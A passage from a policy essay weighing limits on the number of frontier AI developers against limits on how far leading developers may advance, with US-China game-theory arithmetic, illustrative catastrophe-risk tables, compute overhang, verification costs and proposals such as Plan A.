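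The complaint is strongest when governments hold back the leaders while also blocking the followers' means of catching up. A limit on the number of developers is meant to block those means, so combining the two limits will tend to entrench whoever is ahead. Most people would call this unfair to a domestic competitor, but Amodei presents doing it to China as a condition of slowing down at all.

### Holding down only the number

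A few licensed developers can race as hard as many unlicensed ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who compares the coming acceleration of AI research to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" that rivals must coordinate to slow. His colleague Alex Zhao fears that governments will tolerate catastrophic risks because they are afraid of falling behind. Almost any limit on the number of developers would leave OpenAI in business.

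In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, thinks competition over AI may be less hopeless. He imagines two countries and supposes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if his own rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

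To see what follows, give a world order led by one's own country a value of 1, one led by the rival a value of v, and a shared order the average of the two. Extinction counts as 0. If the rival holds back,

value of rushing = 0.5 × 1

value of holding back = 0.9 × (1 + v) / 2

If its rival holds back, a government does better to hold back too whenever v is greater than 1/9. This includes a government that thinks a world led by its rival would be only a fifth as good as one led by itself. If the rival is going to rush, the government would rather get there first. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and which one the countries end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. A government that doesn't believe the 50% figure will rush in either case.

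Limiting the field to two countries makes such an understanding easier to negotiate, but it leaves the excluded countries with little to gain from it. Non-nuclear states accepted the NPT partly in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Export controls offer China no comparable exchange. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes experts who see the calls to slow down and the calls to press on as two ways of containing China. Whether or not they are right, a government that believes this has strong reason to smuggle chips, copy models and build its own supply chain.

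Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He argues that a large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. Export controls that widened the lead would then raise the risk of war, which they are partly meant to lower.

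### An illustration with both limits

The interaction is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are an illustration and assume that each developer's risk is independent of the others'. The 1% a month is the cap that the AI Futures Project suggested for a single company. If n developers each run a risk p every month for t months,

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

| Developers, over 17 months | Chance of catastrophe |
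|---|---|
| One at 1% a month | 16% |
| Three at 1% | 40% |
| Six at 1% | 64% |
| Three at 0.5% | 23% |
| Three at 0.5%, joined halfway by three more at 1% | 40% |

In this formula, halving the number of developers lowers the total risk as much as halving the risk that each one runs. The last row shows how a rule that makes only the leaders safer can fail to lower the total. The leaders' risk falls by half, but three less careful followers arrive halfway through and bring the total back to 40%. The rule would have reduced it if the followers had arrived later or run a lower risk.

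Limiting the number of developers can fail in a similar way. If one project took over the chips and ambitions of three companies, and ran a 3% risk each month as a result, it would be as dangerous as the three companies combined.

Slowing down without lowering the monthly risk raises the total risk, because it adds up every month. If three developers take 34 months instead of 17 and each still runs a 1% risk a month, the total is 64%. The delay lowers the total only if it cuts the monthly risk by more than half. Over 17 months, shared mistakes would bring the total for three or six developers closer to the 16% for one.

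### What builds up behind the line

While a limit on the leaders is in force, companies may also keep buying chips that they can't use to develop stronger models. The AI Futures Project calls this surplus "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff once an agreement collapses.

When the cap in Larsen and Dean's example ends, the company's research share returns from 15% to 64%, and its research compute immediately increases 4.3-fold. Suppose instead that the company's total compute doubles every year and regulators keep lowering the cap to hold research compute constant. This stricter rule slows the company more while it lasts, but ending it after two years increases research compute 17-fold.

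While a freeze stops the leaders from advancing, algorithms keep improving and chips keep getting cheaper. If five developers could afford a capability when the freeze began, dozens may be able to afford it two years later, and all of them may advance past the limit when it ends. Ending the limit can therefore suddenly increase the number of developers at the frontier.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" so that a country that breaks out of an agreement can't count on keeping its chips. Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, in which countries deliberately build data centres where a rival could strike them if cooperation broke down. Such threats create their own dangers in a crisis, and the project thinks a slowdown in one country has less need for them. Governments could also limit the build-up by capping chip production, but they would give up the useful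 work the extra chips could do in the meantime.

### Checking many developers

When an agreement binds many developers, inspectors have to check them all. If every state inspects every other, two states need two sets of inspectors and ten states need 90. A common inspectorate would need far fewer people, but all ten governments would have to trust it.

The project's international proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would have each country regulate its own companies while the others verify the results. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project defends it in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the interview, report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the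 cost of each new data centre.

The remaining 1% matters more under a fixed limit on the leaders than under one that rises gradually, which tolerates more cheating. Carlsmith calculates that if the leaders stop completely and algorithms keep improving almost threefold a year, a secret project with 10% of their compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. AI that does its own research could shorten both periods, while a ban on algorithmic research could lengthen them. Kokotajlo's plan lets the approved projects continue slowly, so he expects a covert project on smuggled chips to stay behind.

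Someone has to decide when to raise the limit on how far the leaders can advance. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety case, approve the next step and keep the company's secrets. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could do this for rival countries. If Chinese staff review an American safety case, the US government will assume that the algorithms described in it have leaked, perhaps to secret projects that would then catch up sooner. Preventing secret algorithmic research altogether would require surveillance that he finds scary in itself.

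### How restraint can backfire

Governments may try to solve this problem by merging the projects or letting one dominant country enforce the rules, which is the outcome Carlsmith fears most. Limiting how far developers may advance would then have led to the same concentration of power as an extreme limit on the number of developers. Domestic regulation doesn't carry the same danger, because a regulator can stop a company without owning one, as aviation regulators do when they ground aircraft.

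Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, either because only democracies restrain themselves or because joint safety reviews reveal their methods. Badly designed rules could provoke a backlash and leave AI no safer. And a society that has capped AI development for years may be unprepared for the accumulated progress when it arrives.

Delay does harm even if everything goes well, because people keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and the world stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith estimates the background risk at about 0.75% a year for an individual and 0.1% a year for civilisation. He considers a further year of delay worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks a few years of delay would easily meet this test, but decades might not.

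He still wants governments to build the ability to slow AI down. He thinks a large coalition could probably maintain a limit based on compute for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He also accepts that the downsides of restraint could at some point outweigh its benefits, even while a significant risk from AI remains.

### Which limit first

Governments can first limit the number of developers, first limit how far the leaders advance, or negotiate both limits together. Anthropic has argued for widening the gap between America and China, and urges America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. According to The Decoder, Anthropic forecasts that closing the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access, and cracking down on distillation, would bring a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would allow a much longer slowdown than today's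 lead of 4 to 8 months. But the leaders would eventually have to use the extra time for safety, and companies and governments that have raced to get ahead may prefer to stay there. The wider gap might also frighten Beijing.

The AI Futures Project would slow American companies first and extend the rules abroad as soon as possible. The US government could take the first step without other countries' consent. The rules would also provide experience for designing an international agreement, and China might follow the example because it wants safe AI too. If China didn't, the project estimates that the slowdown could gain a year or so at most. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, but would take longer to set up.

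*Plan A* combines both limits in one deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both sides audit. The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. China has a reason to accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. For the same reason, Washington would be harder to persuade. In return, the United States would get a slowdown that doesn't let China overtake it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

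According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who proposed the plan put the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. These are guesses by people who want the plan to succeed. Scher and colleagues also aim for a single bargain, but offer a version that builds up to it in stages.

The two limits can partly be pursued together. Securing model weights and blocking fraudulent accounts lets a domestic slowdown last longer, and a government can do both at once without another country's agreement. Neither measure deprives China of anything it could openly claim a right to. Chip controls are different because they are the main source of the American compute advantage and also one of the main things Beijing would want Washington to give up. Amodei would keep the controls while pursuing coordination with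 China. That would preserve the American lead if talks fail, but it gives Beijing little reason to expect a bargain that would treat it as an equal.

A government has to begin talks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argued before a September meeting on AI that key groups may not take pacing seriously until the American or Chinese government calls it at least a possibility. That month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline limits neither the number of developers nor how far they advance, but the two governments would need something like it to jointly run either limit.
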